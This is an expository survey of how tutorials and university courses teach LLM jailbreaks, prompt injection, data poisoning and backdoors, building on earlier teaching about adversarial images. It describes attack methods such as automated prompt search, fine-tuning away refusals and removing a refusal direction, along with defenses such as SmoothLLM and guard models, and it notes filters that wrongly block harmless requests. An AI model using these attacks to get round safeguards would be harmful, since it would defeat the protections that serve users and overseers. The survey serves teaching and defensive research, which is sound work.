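Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were teaching adversarial examples before chatbots became popular. In *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, a tutorial at the EMNLP conference, Chang, He and colleagues (2021) showed how to use them to "debug" language software. Most of the systems they discussed classified text or answered questions about it, and an attacker could fool them with synonyms, misspellings or paraphrases. They also gave an example with no attacker. In 2017 Israeli police detained a man for several hours after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic post, "Good morning", into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them". The tutorial covered both attacks and defenses, including adversarial training and certified robustness, two defenses familiar from work on images. Certification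 is difficult for text because the number of possible versions of a sentence grows exponentially with its length. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The reading list included work that handles this with interval bounds, the method in Kolter and Mądry's notes.

### NAACL 2024 and the stages of a model's life

By 2024 the models were chatbots, and tutorials had to cover many more kinds of harm. In *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) planned a half-day tutorial for the NAACL conference in June and expected about 300 people. They wrote that no tutorial at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had covered the topic well in the past four years. The EMNLP tutorial did cover attacks on training data and on text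 generation, but not chatbots, privacy or copyright.

Chen and colleagues gave 35 minutes each to four topics: model training, model use, privacy, and copyright.

The part on training covered poisoned data. *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of LLMs* (Chen, 2024) cites an attack that cost $60 and altered less than 0.01% of a data set with millions of examples. The resulting backdoor worked more than 60% of the time. Chatbots also give attackers new data to poison, such as the examples that teach a model to follow instructions and the human ratings of its replies. Defenders can remove suspicious data or give it less weight, as Biggio and Roli taught, or look for hidden triggers when the model is in use.

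The part on use covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and misleading worked examples. One of the defenses, BackdoorAlign, is meant for companies that let customers train a model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. The company adds safety examples containing a secret phrase to the customer's data, then attaches the phrase to every later request. The phrase works like a backdoor trigger, but it makes the model respond safely.

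Under privacy, Chen and colleagues covered attacks that find out whose data a model was trained on or extract the data itself. Under copyright, they covered attacks on the model's owner, in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's replies. One watermark, GINSEW, splits the vocabulary into two groups and varies the model's probability of choosing from each group in a sine wave. A copy trained on the replies picks up the same wave, which the owner can detect. Earlier watermarks relied on choosing particular synonyms, so a copier could remove them by swapping the synonyms at random.

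This syllabus covers most of the attacks in Biggio and Roli's table, but leaves jailbreaks with only a share of one 35-minute session.

### ACL 2024, from the panda to jailbreaks

Two months later, a group from the University of California, Riverside taught a narrower tutorial at the ACL conference in Bangkok. Four of its eight contributors gave their field as security, three as NLP and one as both. The slides for *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) open with a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after faint noise is added. This picture, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper, illustrates the same point as Kolter and Mądry's pig. Fu and colleagues describe such attacks as a fundamental weakness that remains after a decade of study.

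The next slides show a model answering a harmful request, safety training that makes it refuse, and a jailbreak that gets the answer anyway. Fu and colleagues then classify attackers by white-, gray- and black-box access, as teachers of image robustness do. They show the panda again when they reach models that accept pictures as well as text. This time, the noise makes the network detect a weapon, and the accompanying question is harmless on its own.

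The comparison between the panda image and jailbreaks is loose. Fu and colleagues define adversarial attacks as inputs that "appear normal to humans", but their jailbreak example ends in obvious gibberish. A chatbot user who wants forbidden help doesn't need the request to look normal.

Fu and colleagues also respond to the objection that people could search for harmful information online. They say the attacks are not mainly about extracting information, since an attacker may want a chatbot to encourage self-harm, spread propaganda or write code with hidden flaws. In another example, a job applicant adds text to a weak résumé and changes a hiring model's answer from "Do not hire" to "Hire". This is an ordinary evasion attack, much like the spammer's, and needs no forbidden content.

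The three-hour schedule included 75 minutes on types of attack: 35 on text attacks, 25 on attacks that combine text with other media, and 15 on other types. Another 40 minutes covered causes and defenses.

### Why safety training fails

The slides titled *Causes of Vulnerabilities in LLM* start with competing objectives and mismatched generalization, two causes that Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

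Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless. As a simplified example, suppose a model scores each possible reply for helpfulness and harmlessness and gives the reply with the higher total. For a harmful request, complying earns 3 points for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while refusing earns 0 and 5, so the model refuses. An attacker then adds ordinary-looking instructions that a refusal would break, which lowers the refusal's helpfulness to −4. Refusing now totals 1 and complying still totals 3, so the model complies, although the request is as harmful as before. Real models don't add up points like this, but their training rewards both qualities, and an attacker can exploit conflicts between them.

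Mismatched generalization means that a model understands more kinds of input than it has learned to refuse. Its original training text includes codes, rare languages and web pages full of irrelevant material, while safety training uses a smaller and cleaner set of examples. The model may therefore understand a harmful request whose unusual form is unlike anything it learned to refuse. The CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM failed in a similar way, because it had learned to resist only the perturbations used in its training.

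According to Fu and colleagues, developers do safety training only on text and only on the language model. When they then connect a network that reads images, the model can receive more kinds of input, but the safety training covers no more of them than before.

Larger models may widen this gap, since they can interpret more unusual inputs, such as messages in a code that a small filter can't decode. The presenters therefore repeat a recommendation from the research for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as capable as the model they protect.

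The last two causes are that customers who can train a model further can undo its refusals with harmful examples, and that filtering out those examples isn't enough to prevent this. Examples that only teach obedience can also undo refusals, and even ordinary training data can weaken safety.

The argument about filters comes from computer security. Suppose a program runs a copy of a malware detector on itself and attacks only if the detector reports nothing. The detector is then wrong whatever it reports. No detector can therefore be right about every program, and the presenters conclude that filtering with a language model is "undecidable" too. The argument rules out a perfect filter, but it gives no error rate. A filter could still catch nearly all real attacks, especially if its owner accepts some false alarms.

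### ACL 2025 and the security of whole systems

Ten presenters taught another ACL tutorial in Vienna on July 27, 2025, the same month as ICML's tutorial on jailbreaking. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025) was meant to go beyond attacks that consist of a single prompt. Guardrails are controls on what a model accepts and produces, such as filters and topic limits. Seven of the presenters had ties to NVIDIA, a chip company that also develops guardrail software. Leon Derczynski, who had helped teach the NAACL tutorial, was president of SIGSEC, ACL's interest group on security. According to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), researchers had proposed the group in July 2023, and it held its first workshop five days after the tutorial.

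The three syllabi divide their time very differently. The 2025 figures come from the tentative schedule on the tutorial's web page, *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025).

| | NAACL 2024 | ACL 2024 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 190 minutes | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Main division | Training, use, privacy, copyright | Kinds of input | Kinds of protection |
| Attacks at the time of use | 35 minutes, including defenses | 75 minutes | 30 minutes, including testing tools |
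| Poisoned training data | 35 minutes | No separate session | Part of a 25-minute session |
| Privacy and copyright | 70 minutes | No separate session | No separate session |

*LLM Security* lists what is new about attacking language models. First, most people use a system rather than a bare model. Attackers and testers reach ChatGPT through other software, which its developer can change within days of learning about a weakness, so a researcher who repeats a test a week later may be testing something different. The presenters recommend being exact about what is being tested, and they accept a downloaded model run with standard software as close enough to a bare model.

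Most attacks on language models succeed only some of the time, while a working attack on ordinary software tends to work every time. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, but the rate means little without the number of attempts. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The presenters also describe unstable payloads. In conventional security, the payload is the code that an attacker wants to run, and once in place it runs regardless of what it does. With a language model, the same jailbreak may fail for hate speech but work for another request. If it succeeds on 80% of one kind of request and 10% of another, its overall success rate is 45% on an even mix but 73% when 90% of the requests are of the first kind. A change in the list of requests can therefore look like a change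 in the model's security.

Traditional security also defines harm more narrowly, as a loss of the standard triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that secrets leak, data become unreliable or systems stop running. The presenters find this too narrow because people also expect a generative model to behave properly. If a user gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm, for example, none of these three losses occurs. SIGSEC's definition therefore covers all "failure modes of LLMs in use", along with their causes and remedies.

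The broader definition includes harms that matter, but it doesn't require an attacker, so an ordinary factual error could count as a security failure. Biggio and Roli's model of the attacker avoids this problem, and its broader sense of integrity already covers jailbreaks.

The presenters list the need for rigorous tests, responsible disclosure, the arms race and the difficulty of detecting failures as issues that continue from older security work. They advise telling the developer about a weakness before publishing it, commonly allowing 30 to 90 days. ACL has required disclosure at its conferences since April 2025. New attacks often start in small online groups, reach social media within a week and appear in preprints after one to three months. A reviewed paper may take more than a year, and by then the developer has often fixed the weakness.

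### Tests that keep changing

Because attacks change so quickly, the presenters distinguish benchmarks, which give comparable scores on a fixed test, from tools for discovering new failures. One such tool is garak, a program that Derczynski developed, which runs more than 150 attacks. It compares a model's score with those of recent, mostly open models:

Z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

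If a model resists 67% of attempts and the others average 80% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, its Z is −2, which is very poor. But a model that resists 30% gets a Z of +2 if the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 5 points. The presenters warn that a model can get a high relative score like this even when every model did badly. They also recalculate the averages every few months, so a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

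The presenters sort jailbreaks in several ways. Token-level attacks search for strings of tokens that people can't read. They usually require the model's parameters and are easy to filter. Prompt-level attacks use readable language, usually work without the parameters, and are hard to filter. An attack may also take several turns. Human testers are good at inventing new attacks but are expensive, while automated methods can run at scale but have trouble finding varied attacks. WildTeaming, a project by some of the presenters and their colleagues, draws on both approaches. It collects tactics from real chat logs, groups them into about 5,700 clusters, and uses a language model to combine them.

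### Filters on inputs and outputs

Unreadable attacks give a filter something to measure. In the 2024 tutorial, Al Mamun, in *Defenses against Adversarial attacks on LLMs*, covered a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = (1 / product of the tokens' probabilities)^(1/n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, or 10. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity. In tests by Neel Jain and colleagues, a search-based attack succeeded 79% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 96% against another model, Guanaco. The perplexity filter stopped all of these prompts, but it also blocked many ordinary requests. An attacker who knows about the filter can write fluent text instead, so the result doesn't show that the filter would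 withstand an adaptive attack.

Another filter, by Aounon Kumar and colleagues, is a certified defense. It deletes tokens from the prompt one by one and checks every shortened version for harmful content. If an attacker has added up to ten tokens at the end, one of the versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever its checker would have caught the original. The guarantee has a clear perturbation set Δ, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. The extra checks also cause more false alarms. If each of 11 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would block about 10% of harmless prompts.

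SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies. Alexander Robey and colleagues, who designed it, found that swapping 10% of characters cut the success rate of a search-based attack to below 1%. Voting helps only if the random changes spoil the attack most of the time. With five independent copies, an attack that works on each copy 20% of the time gets a majority about 6% of the time. If it works on each copy 80% of the time, as a readable request with a few typos might, it gets a majority about 94% of the time.

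By 2025, much of the teaching on filters concerned guard models, which are language models trained to detect whether a request or reply breaks a written policy. *LLM Safety* (2025) compares two of them. WildGuard was trained on 92,000 examples, most generated with OpenAI's GPT-4, which limits its commercial use. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 was trained on 35,000 examples with fewer restrictions.

The best evidence for guard models in the 2025 slides is a test on Tulu 2, an open chatbot. Attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time without a filter and 2.4% with WildGuard. With four other filter settings, they succeeded between 12% and 53% of the time. WildGuard's training data included attacks made with WildTeaming, so it was well prepared for attacks of that kind. Someone who attacks the filter and the chatbot together might succeed much more than 2.4% of the time.

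Filters can also block harmless requests. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process only wants to stop a program. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it blocks 198 harmless requests, about twice as many as the 100 harmful ones it was meant to stop.

Customers also disagree about what is harmful. The presenters contrast a game company that allows graphic fights with a publisher of children's books for Arab and Islamic regions that forbids almost all violence. The same sentence can be safe for one and unsafe for the other, whereas the pig photograph has one correct label for everybody. The presenters call custom policies an open problem and expect a strong general-purpose model to follow them better than today's specialized guards.

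### Further training and changes inside the model

Refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. *LLM Safety* warns that this training can be shallow. A model may learn to recognize the wording of harmful requests but not the intent behind them, or it may refuse in conversation but fail when the same topic appears in a multiple-choice question.

In unlearning, the developer takes harmful replies and moves the parameters up the gradient of the loss, the reverse of ordinary training, so those replies become less likely. Al Mamun reports that unlearning cut the rate of harmful replies to new harmful prompts from 51.5% to 1% in Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, while ordinary further training left it at 52.5%. The table doesn't show how useful the model remained, which matters because a model that answered everything with nonsense would also score near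 zero.

A third kind of training teaches the model whose instructions to prioritize. *LLM Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) explains an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's. This would help against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but in the tests the tutorial cites, models often still followed the user when the two conflicted.

Other methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025) gives a simple recipe for a steering vector:

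v = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

If two units average 3 and 1 on harmful prompts and 1 and 1 on harmless ones, the difference, v, is (2, 0). Adding v while the model writes can push it toward refusing. Most methods first test whether the prompt looks harmful, so that ordinary replies stay unchanged. They work well on prompts like those used to calculate v, but worse on other prompts and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. A related method that strengthened a single refusal feature made a model safer, but also less helpful and less factually accurate. Because refusal depends heavily on one direction, an attacker who has the parameters can remove that direction.

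Circuit breakers train a model so that internal states that would lead to harmful replies lead to incoherent text or refusals instead. Their designers argued that this should work against any attack because it targets the harmful output rather than the wording of the request. Leo Schwinn and colleagues then changed the optimizer and starting point of an existing attack and succeeded against circuit breakers 100% of the time. Their attack directly alters the model's internal representation of the text, so a customer typing into a website could not use it. Still, small changes to an attack overturned the original robustness result, as had happened with many image defenses.

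The method closest to the 2018 tutorial is in *Agent Safety* (2025). An attacker and a defender, both played by the same language model, learn from each other, and a verifier scores each exchange. With r as the score for a safe reply y to a request x, the presenters write the game as

minimize over x: the maximum over y of r(x, y)

The defender moves second here because it reads the request before answering. Kolter and Mądry had the attacker move last, after training had fixed the parameters. That order is harder for the defender, and a released chatbot faces it too. In tests by a team that included some of the presenters, training with the defender moving second made the model substantially better at refusing harmful requests, with few extra refusals of harmless ones. The presenters still call safety training "an eternal cat-and-mouse game".

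### System design and agents

Since no single defense worked in every case, the 2025 presenters recommended combining training, steering the model while it runs, and filtering its inputs and outputs. They modeled this on aircraft engines, which have separate systems to detect fire, vibration and falling oil pressure. If three filters each independently miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% get past all three.

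The analogy is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because an attacker, unlike an engine fire, looks for gaps in the defenses. One disguise may also fool several layers built from similar language models. Layers probably still help, but the only way to measure how much is to attack the whole system.

System design matters more for agents, which use a language model to browse websites, run code or send messages. *Agent Safety* explains why a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe agent. An agent can lose money or leak private data through a series of steps that each look harmless, and its tools bypass filters that only read text. The main recommendation is to test agents in realistic simulations. The presenters had much more evidence of agents failing than of defenses working.

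### Tutorials after ACL 2025

Later tutorials extended the subject to other languages and media. In *Beyond Guardrails*, a tutorial at the Asia-Pacific ACL conference in Mumbai, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2025) covered safety in several languages and in models that handle images. They also invited other researchers to submit accepted papers for inclusion, which helps keep the syllabus current in a field that changes every few months.

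ACL's main conference had no tutorial devoted to attacks in 2026. The *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) lists six tutorials, and the closest is on "knowledge control", which means removing or changing what a trained model knows or does. Its methods include unlearning and interventions while the model runs, both of which the earlier tutorials had taught as defenses against jailbreaks. Kai-Wei Chang, one of the EMNLP 2021 presenters, helped prepare the tutorial. ECCV, a computer vision conference, scheduled a tutorial for September 2026 on the safety of language models and vision-language models, *From Hallucination Detection to Adversarial Defense* (Franchi, 2026).

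## The ICML 2025 jailbreaking tutorial and courses that pair images with language models

In July 2025, the same month as ACL's tutorial on guardrails, ICML held the tutorial *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Hassani, Karbasi and Robey, 2025). It covered attacks, defenses and evaluations, in that order, with special attention to robots and agents. Alex Robey had followed nearly the same order in February 2024 as a guest lecturer at the University of Pennsylvania, in a course that had just taught attacks on image classifiers. The course's slides show in detail how lecturers move from those attacks to jailbreaks.

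### The tutorial's aims and its claim of safer models

According to its abstract, ICML's *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems* reviews recent algorithms and their mathematics, discusses open problems, and goes through free Python code for the leading methods. The presenters write that the first jailbreaks tried to get models to produce harmful text, such as copyrighted or illegal material, and that newer ones try to make an agent violate its user's privacy or a robot do physical harm. In the worst case, they write, future attacks might get a system to copy itself or seek power.

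In a talk five months earlier, *Jailbreaking AI-Controlled Robots*, Robey (2025) explained that a robot controlled by a language model can inherit any weakness in the model's refusals. Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is also harder with robots, because it matters whether the robot can physically do what the model's text describes.

The presenters claim that two years of work on attacks and defenses "has resulted in safer models". They say OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 models resist a variety of jailbreaks well, but that acceptable safety "remains a work in progress". The abstract contains no figures to support these claims.

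Robey's 2024 lecture contains some evidence for it. His group's automated attack, PAIR, uses one language model to write and revise prompts for another. It had low success rates against Llama 2 and the first two versions of Claude, which Robey attributed to their safety training. This suggests that developers can make a particular attack fail much more often, but not that research on jailbreaks was the reason.

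Later evidence is less favorable. *Attacks on LLMs and Their Friends* (Park, 2026), a lecture at the South Korean university POSTECH, lists results for an attack on reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The attacker saw only the models' outputs, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time against both o4-mini, a member of the o-series, and Claude 4 Sonnet, a successor to Claude 3. A model can resist older attacks better and still fail against a new one designed for models of its kind, as many image defenses had, so these results don't contradict the presenters outright. But they make the claim of safer models most plausible for attacks that developers already know about.

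### From image attacks to jailbreaks at Pennsylvania

Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur taught the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 7000* (2024), a course on trustworthy machine learning for students who already knew the basics. In February, the class studied adversarial images, then adversarial training and randomized smoothing, then language models with Robey, and finally formal verification. Formal verification means proving that a network has no adversarial examples within a given limit. One homework assignment covered adversarial robustness.

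Eight of the 40 slides in University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 5* (2024), the one on adversarial images, come from Kolter and Mądry's tutorial. They cover FGSM, PGD and targeted attacks. The instructors added a comparison with control engineering, where a small change in a sensor reading should not cause a drastic change in what a machine does. They define robustness at an image x in similar terms:

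if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then x and x′ get the same label

This definition requires stability but not accuracy, so a classifier that labels every picture a truck satisfies it. Kolter and Mądry's robust error avoids this problem because it compares the network's predictions with the correct labels.

About a week later, Robey, in *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, defined jailbreaking attacks as algorithms that search for prompts that make a model "generate objectionable content". If G is the attacker's goal, P the prompt and R the model's reply to P, the problem is

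maximize over P: the probability that JB(R, G) = 1

JB is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply is objectionable and 0 otherwise. The two lectures' definitions compare as follows:

| | Image lecture | Jailbreak lecture |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker looks for | A change δ to a given picture | A whole prompt P |
| Limit | No value may change by more than ε | None in the general definition |
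| What the attacker maximizes | The loss | The probability that the judge returns 1 |
| Success | The label changes | The reply is objectionable |
| How to check | Compare two labels | Look for a set phrase, or ask a language model or a safety classifier |

Both definitions describe a search for an input, so students who followed the first lecture would have recognized the second problem. Checking whether an attack succeeded is less familiar. Robey's three kinds of judge can disagree. If a reply begins by agreeing to help and then says nothing useful, a phrase check might count it as a jailbreak, but a careful reader would not.

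The judge's verdict is also either 0 or 1, so it gives an attacker no gradient to follow, much like a classifier that rounds its input. The search-based attack in Robey's lecture therefore maximizes the probability that the reply begins in a chosen way, which changes more smoothly. An attack can raise this probability without producing a real jailbreak.

Robey presented jailbreaking as part of the same field as adversarial images. His timeline runs from adversarial robustness in 2012, through shifts between training data and real data in 2019, to AI safety in 2023, with the problems becoming more realistic. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because people do type them into chatbots.

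### Randomized smoothing

Before Robey's visit, the class had learned randomized smoothing, a defense that he would adapt for chatbots. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 6* (2024) teaches the method, which comes from a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier, g. To label a picture x, g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, and runs f on all of them. It then returns the most common label.

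Students might have found this surprising, because they had learned in the previous lecture that training on random points near each image "doesn't work". Such training fails because f can still be wrong in a small region that random points rarely hit, and an attacker will look for that region. Smoothing relies on f's answers across a cloud of noisy copies, so to change the result, the attacker has to move the cloud far enough that most of the copies get a different label.

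The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that there are two labels, "pig" and "airliner", and that f calls a noisy copy of the picture "pig" with probability p. As long as p is above one half, g's answer stays "pig" for every perturbation whose L2 length is below

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guaranteed distance is 0.58. If p is only 0.84, the distance falls to about 0.25.

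In the proof, the easiest classifier f to attack, given p, is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. If 99% of the cloud lies on the "pig" side of this boundary, the cloud's center is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, and most copies are still labeled "pig" until the center crosses it. For a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the cloud at least as far.

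Ford, Gilmer and their colleagues use the same geometry to reach a more pessimistic result about errors in noise. The classifier f may still make errors within the guaranteed distance, but they don't change the outcome of the vote used in smoothing.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a finite number of copies. If f labels all 1,000 copies "pig", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a guaranteed distance of 2.46σ. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation but raises the distance only to 3.81σ. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a certificate from interval bounds.

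The lecture begins with the L∞ definition of robustness, but smoothing's guarantee uses L2. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, an L2 distance of 0.58 covers every change of up to about 2.7/255 per value, well below the usual 8/255. Adding more noise can extend the guarantee, but it also lowers accuracy by hiding detail that f uses.

One slide wrongly calls smoothing the first method to give mathematical guarantees of robustness. Wong and Kolter had already certified networks in 2017, and their paper appears just before Cohen's on the University of Pennsylvania reading list. Smoothing made it possible to certify large networks, because it relies only on a network's answers, not its internal structure.

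### SmoothLLM

Robey wanted a jailbreak defense to stop attacks, including adaptive ones, without making ordinary replies worse. He also wanted it to avoid retraining, need few extra queries, and work with models whose parameters are secret. He considered adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which he called "two core themes" from research on adversarial images. Adversarial training means retraining the model, so he started from smoothing and developed SmoothLLM, the filter that makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. A judge decides whether the reply to each copy is a jailbreak, and the user gets a reply that agrees with the majority. In Robey's example with four copies, the model refuses three and complies with one, so the user gets a refusal.

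The method assumes that random character changes damage the attack more than they damage an honest request. Robey first tested this without any voting. The search-based attack, which adds unreadable text to a request, succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 52% against Llama 2. Changing 5–10% of the characters brought both rates below 5%.

The result depends heavily on q. Suppose an attack adds 100 characters and fails if five or more of them change. If each character has an independent 10% chance of changing, the attack works in 2.4% of the copies and almost never wins the vote. If the chance is 2%, the attack works in 95% of the copies, and voting makes it even more reliable.

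Robey reported that random swaps with voting cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 100 for Vicuna and 50 for Llama 2. These figures are for models and attacks from 2023. They don't show how SmoothLLM would do against an adaptive attack, because the search-based attack was not designed to get around it. Robey also tried SmoothLLM against PAIR, whose readable prompts are a harder test of the assumption about typing errors.

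SmoothLLM lacks the guarantee that made smoothing attractive for images. Robey lists certified robustness as the goal of randomized smoothing but only empirical robustness as the goal of a jailbreak defense. The image guarantee covers every perturbation below a certain length, whereas the 2.4% in the example depends on how fragile one attack is, and an attacker can look for a less fragile one.

The vote also determines less of the output than it does in image classification, where it chooses the label. SmoothLLM's vote decides only whether the user gets a harmless reply or a jailbroken one, and either reply answers a damaged copy of the prompt. If 10% of characters change, a three-digit number in a question survives intact in about 73% of the copies, so the user could easily get the answer to a different sum. Robey included a test on ordinary instructions for this reason. The model also has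 to write N replies instead of one.

### The same sequence at other universities

The tentative schedule for the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) has one lecture each on adversarial images, robust training, formal verification and jailbreaking, all within ten days. In 2024, the course spent at least two classes on verification, after the one on language models.

Other lecturers also start with images. *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Jia, 2024), a single lecture at the University of Southern California, spends most of its 29 slides on image classifiers, then covers typing errors and paraphrases, and reaches jailbreaks on slide 27. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) covers images and jailbreaks in consecutive classes. Its slides recap FGSM, PGD and smoothing, then introduce jailbreaking and prompt injection as "Adversarial Examples for Text".

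At the University of Idaho, Alex Vakanski grouped the material by attack and defense instead of by type of model. *Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Vakanski, 2024) compares attacks on images and text, then explains how language models work over dozens of slides. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but changing one word can alter the meaning of a sentence, and L2 and L∞ don't measure differences between texts. Students then presented papers on the search-based attack and on prompt injection. The next lecture, *Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (Vakanski, 2024), covers obfuscated gradients, adversarial training and certified defenses for images, and ends with defenses for language models.

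Vakanski's definition of an adversarial text fits jailbreaks poorly. It requires that a typical person would still classify the altered text correctly. That works for a positive movie review altered so that a program classifies it as negative, but a jailbreak has no correct label for a person to recognize.

The threat model carries over more easily. Jia's list of attacker abilities includes replacing the input completely, so it already covers jailbreaks, where, as he notes, the user can type anything. Park likewise describes the attacker's abilities for most of the attacks in his 2026 lecture. In one, the target is a chatbot that looks up passages in a database before answering. The attacker can't see inside the chatbot but can add a limited number of passages to the database and choose which questions to corrupt.

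Park's lecture is part of POSTECH's *AI Security (CSED490H)*, a course on attacking AI systems. The course covers adversarial images in week 2, attacks on language models in week 5 and agents in week 12. It covers defenses only in week 13, under the title "Feasible Directions toward Defense Methods". In a 2025 lecture outside this course, Park introduced certified defenses, including smoothing, by showing that PGD always fools a classifier trained against FGSM.

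Some lecturers list their sources, which makes their borrowing easy to trace. *Adversarial Robustness*, the 2025 lecture from Cornell's Trustworthy AI course, cites Kolter and Mądry's notes, a lecture by Jia and Pennsylvania's Lecture 5. It also follows Jia in rejecting two simpler defenses before introducing adversarial training. The first is training on random noise. The second is retraining once on adversarial examples made for the finished model, which fails because the attacker can find new ones for the retrained model.

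The Cornell lecture covers only images, apart from a slide on text, while Jia and the Pennsylvania instructors went on to language models. Later classes in the Cornell course covered language models topic by topic, with readings on poisoning and copying them alongside older papers on other systems.

Courses that focus on other parts of the subject also used Kolter and Mądry's notes. Fioretto (2024) used them in *Responsible AI*, a University of Virginia seminar on fairness, safety and privacy. Sharan (2025) adapted their treatment of exact search in *CSCI 699*, a USC course, before turning to randomized smoothing. Northeastern University's *CS 4973 / CS 6983* drew on the security tradition instead. In 2024 it listed Biggio and Roli's survey as optional reading and covered evasion attacks and prompt injection in the same class.

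Few lecturers say why they start with images, but XLab, a University of Chicago group that publishes a free online guide to AI security, explains its choice. The group considers FGSM, black-box attacks and the testing of image models the foundation of the field and worth learning, even though they have little direct connection with catastrophic risks. It also wants students to learn to judge which defenses will last, so one exercise has them work out why a defense with obfuscated gradients fails. The guide covers SmoothLLM later, among the defenses against jailbreaks. Lecturers may also start with images because they already had good slides and notes on them.

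Not every course starts with images. A USC seminar in spring 2026 introduced trustworthiness and then, in its second week, covered backdoors and jailbreaks of language and vision-language models. Starting with images is common, but these courses are too few, and too many of them are American, to show how common it is.

### Evidence about what students learned

Syllabi and slides record what lecturers planned to teach and in what order, and slide credits show where some of the material came from. They don't show whether students connected the two halves of a course. A student could learn PGD for the homework and then treat jailbreaking as a separate subject.

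A 2025 Harvard course on AI safety is slightly better documented. *CS 2881r Week 3* (Cakar), one student's account of one class, describes a lecture by Boaz Barak on adversarial robustness, a guest lecture by Nicholas Carlini and an experiment by three students. In the course evaluation published by Harvard (2025), 35 students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. They evidently liked the course, but the rating doesn't measure whether the robustness class changed how they would test a chatbot. A better test would be to give a flawed evaluation of a jailbreak defense to students who had studied image attacks and to similar students who had not, and compare how many in each group found the flaw.

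## What changes when the image formulation is applied to jailbreaks

Courses that teach image attacks and jailbreaks together present both as a search for an input that makes a model fail. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark that Robey helped build, state the jailbreaker's search much as Robey did in his lecture. If T\* is the set of all token sequences, LLM(P) is the model's reply to prompt P, and JUDGE returns 1 when the reply meets the harmful goal G and 0 otherwise, the defender's problem has the same form as Kolter and Mądry's:

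minimize over θ: the average over goals G of [ the maximum over P in T\* of JUDGE(LLM(P), G) ]

Each term, however, has lost a property that image researchers relied on.

### Tokens and unlimited text

PGD can increase the loss on an image in small steps because a pixel can get slightly brighter. Text can't be changed this gradually because tokens are discrete, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token texts. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes automated search over text as close to random search. It adds that people still find stronger jailbreaks than programs do, whereas programs had found the strongest attacks on images.

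A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that testers can no longer catch a faulty attack by removing the limit on the perturbation. Attacks on chatbots already have no limit, and automated ones still often fail against undefended models. A failure could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search is poor.

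The perturbation set Δ changes even more. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the image leaderboard, uses limits small enough that the true label should stay the same. For jailbreaks, Δ includes almost any text, because developers want the model to withhold certain content whatever the user types.

Without ε, the limit on how much an attack may change an image, researchers lose their common measure of an attack's strength and the defined set of changes that a certified bound has to cover. A judge may also count a jailbreak when the model only repeats harmful text that the user supplied, even though the user has gained nothing and the tester has found no new weakness. Rando and colleagues know of no general standard for excluding such cases.

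Besides changing the prompt, attackers can also train a downloaded model until it stops refusing. This attack would be pointless against an image classifier, since an attacker who can retrain the classifier can simply make it inaccurate. It is a real threat for a chatbot because the attacker wants the harmful answer and doesn't care whether the model still does everything else well.

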